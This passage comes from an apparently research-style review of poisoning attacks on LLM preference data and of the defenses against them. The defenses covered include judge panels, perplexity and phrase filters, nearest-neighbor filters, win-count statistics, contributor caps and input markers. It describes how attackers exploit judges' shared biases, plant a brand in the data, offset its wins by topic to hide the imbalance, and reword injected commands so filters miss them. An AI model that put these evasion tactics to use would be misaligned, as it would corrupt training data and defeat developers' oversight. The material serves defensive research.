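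Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

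These were ordinary mistakes, but an attacker would look for mistakes the judges share. Hossain and colleagues simulated something similar with ten small judges and 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, keeping only the pairs on which at least 75% of the judges agreed. They reversed the reference labels on 20% of the pairs, choosing ones where judges with a strong position bias already favored the answer that the reversal made wrong. About 21% of the pairs that passed the filter were wrong, compared with 10% when the reversals followed simple style cues such as length. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so a developer monitoring it would have thought the judges had become more independent.

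A panel also can't correct a fault in instructions that all its members read, as Ding and colleagues' majority vote showed.

Human reviewers are a more independent check, but they would have trouble spotting the attack in a random sample. Suppose 1% of a dataset's labels are mistakes on planted pairs. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one and will include three on average. If reviewers also dispute a quarter of the honest labels, those three will be mixed in with about 75 other disputed labels. At the rates Li and colleagues quoted for three annotators, the sample would cost about ¥1,250, and relabeling all 260,000 pairs would cost over ¥1 million.

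### Screening the text

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity check measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. Strings produced by an automated search often look like gibberish and score high. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) describes a version that compares overlapping stretches of the text, so that a strange phrase in a normal answer stands out. The check takes little compute because a small model can run it.

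In Google's tests, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attack text but poorly against readable attack text. The paper also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, all of which are common in preference data.

A second kind of filter searches for text addressed to the judge, usually by checking for typical phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. An attacker can evade it by rewording the command. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an attack that searched for effective wording succeeded up to 73.8% of the time without defenses. This fell to 58.4% with a perplexity check and 42.1% with all the tested defenses combined. Training the judge to resist such text, as Zhao and colleagues did for master keys, may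 work better against known tricks.

These filters can catch an answer only if it won its label through strange text or hidden commands. They would miss a clear answer that mentions Pellworth, or a wrong answer that won because it was long and tidy. Alazraki and colleagues, whose attack produces ordinary prose, asked people to spot several kinds of attack. Annotators spotted a given attack at very similar rates, so detection seems to depend more on the attack than on who inspects the answer.

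General anomaly detectors don't reliably catch what the other checks miss. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them on instruction data in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, on a scale where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms.

Nearest-neighbor filters did far better on images. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compared each training picture with the k pictures closest to it in feature space and removed it if its label was not the most common one among them. This works against feature collision because a frog altered to have an airplane's features ends up among airplanes but keeps its frog label. The filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned pictures and only 0.6% of the clean ones. A simpler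 filter, which removed the pictures farthest from the center of their class, caught 395 of the poisoned pictures.

Preference pairs have no classes like "frog" or "airplane", so a developer could instead compare each pair with others whose answers differ in a similar way, and remove it if most of them have the opposite preference. That might expose a mistaken label, but nobody appears to have tried it on planted pairs. A planted pair whose label is deserved would pass this check, because clear answers usually beat vague ones.

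Planted pairs could also pass the check by being one another's nearest neighbors, with labels that agree. Peri and colleagues advise setting k, the number of neighbors compared, to more than twice the number of poisoned examples, so that clean neighbors outnumber poisoned ones. But if no clean pair mentions Pellworth, the extra neighbors can only show how other kinds of answers were judged.

### Counting what wins

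A developer can also ask which names and phrases appear more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. For a word that appears in only one response of a pair, a simple test is:

z = (times chosen − times rejected) / √(times chosen + times rejected)

If Pellworth appears in 400 chosen and 100 rejected responses, z is 13.4. At that win rate, a cutoff of 5, which is strict enough for testing many thousands of words, would flag the brand after about 70 pairs. The numerator of z, chosen minus rejected appearances, is the attacker's net yield, so a planted name that gains from the labels leaves an imbalance whether or not the labels are correct.

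The imbalance doesn't prove an attack, because answers with headings and lists also win more often than they lose. Someone has to read the flagged terms and decide which are suspicious. An attacker could also hide the imbalance by planting responses that answer car repair questions badly and mention Pellworth. Their losses would offset the wins of the good answers about pancakes, so the overall count would look even and the developer would have to search topic by topic.

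Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) automated a broader version of this search in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a small network to describe how the two responses in a pair differ, using 32 features per dataset, and measured which features predict the label. In votes from Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Relabeling the harmful examples behind this pattern improved safety by 37% without hurting general performance. However, the features listed as examples occur in 4% to 45% of a dataset, so a brand planted in 0.2% of pairs would probably not get its own feature.

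In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched the Olmo 3 preference data for concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected responses, and used them to predict how training on the data would change a Llama model. The predictions were accurate for patterns across the whole dataset (R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). They were less accurate for patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt, which often covered only about 0.1% of the data (R² of 0.58). The search is therefore less reliable for finding a payload that an attacker has limited to one topic.

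In a separate test, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as talking about goblins in 5% of the fine-tuning examples and 5% of the preference pairs. Several changes to training greatly reduced the traits, but the team had to know which traits to suppress.

Word counts fail if the payload never appears in words. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a target such as the United Kingdom, had it write short answers, and removed every answer that hinted at the target. Other models fine-tuned on the rest still came to favor it. Word counts and an AI filter each caught 100% of a crude backdoor but at most 6% of these answers, even when the filter had a full description of the attack. Paraphrasing every answer with another model weakened the effect in many cases but didn't reliably remove it.

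The main experiments used fine-tuning data made up entirely of poisoned answers, so they don't show that the same trick would work if only a small share of preference pairs were poisoned. Questioning the trained model directly did help. An AI judge found something odd in 100% of the poisoned model's evaluations and 30% of a clean model's, but the judge did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

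### Limiting what one outsider can supply

A limit on how many pairs each person can contribute works the same way whether the labels are merited or mistaken, because it doesn't depend on the labels. With a cap of 50 pairs per person, an attacker who needs 5% of 260,000 pairs would have to use 260 accounts. An attacker who needs only 100 pairs would have to use two. The evidence is mixed on whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered more than the share, while Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered, with 2,000 poisoned answers in 5,000 working as well as 4,000 in 10,000.

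The cap requires reliable records of who wrote what, and it discards honest work from frequent contributors. In a collection such as WildChat, the limit would have to apply to individual users rather than to the collection as a whole.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another label the answers. This requires two people per pair and does nothing against a clean-label attacker, who never labels anything. Preventing the same outsider from supplying both responses would help more, because the attacker could no longer choose a weak response for the other to beat. This requires generating a new answer for each contributed pair.

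Developers can also mark the candidate responses as data in the judge's input. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* includes several versions of this defense, such as putting markers around the text, warning the judge about manipulation, and repeating the instructions after the responses. These add little text to each call. They are aimed at hidden commands, not at the judge's biases or at labels the responses deserve. An attacker who knows the format can also imitate it, as Zheng and colleagues did with the layout of public benchmarks. Markers that change at random with every call would be harder to imitate.

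The strictest option is to use only responses from models the developer trusts, which shuts out the response author. This may reduce variety, depending partly on how the developer asks for answers. Movva and colleagues compared a dataset that sampled 21 models separately with one that asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values. The 21 models differed more in style, tone and willingness to answer, while the single model's answers differed more in content.

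In some reinforcement learning, the policy writes all the responses and a fixed rule scores them. Sanderson and colleagues call this essentially robust to preference poisoning because no outside preference labels enter the training, though they cite an attack on a version in which untrusted computers wrote some of the responses. Outsiders may still supply the prompts, and Guo and colleagues used about 200 prompts to plant a backdoor in rule-scored training.
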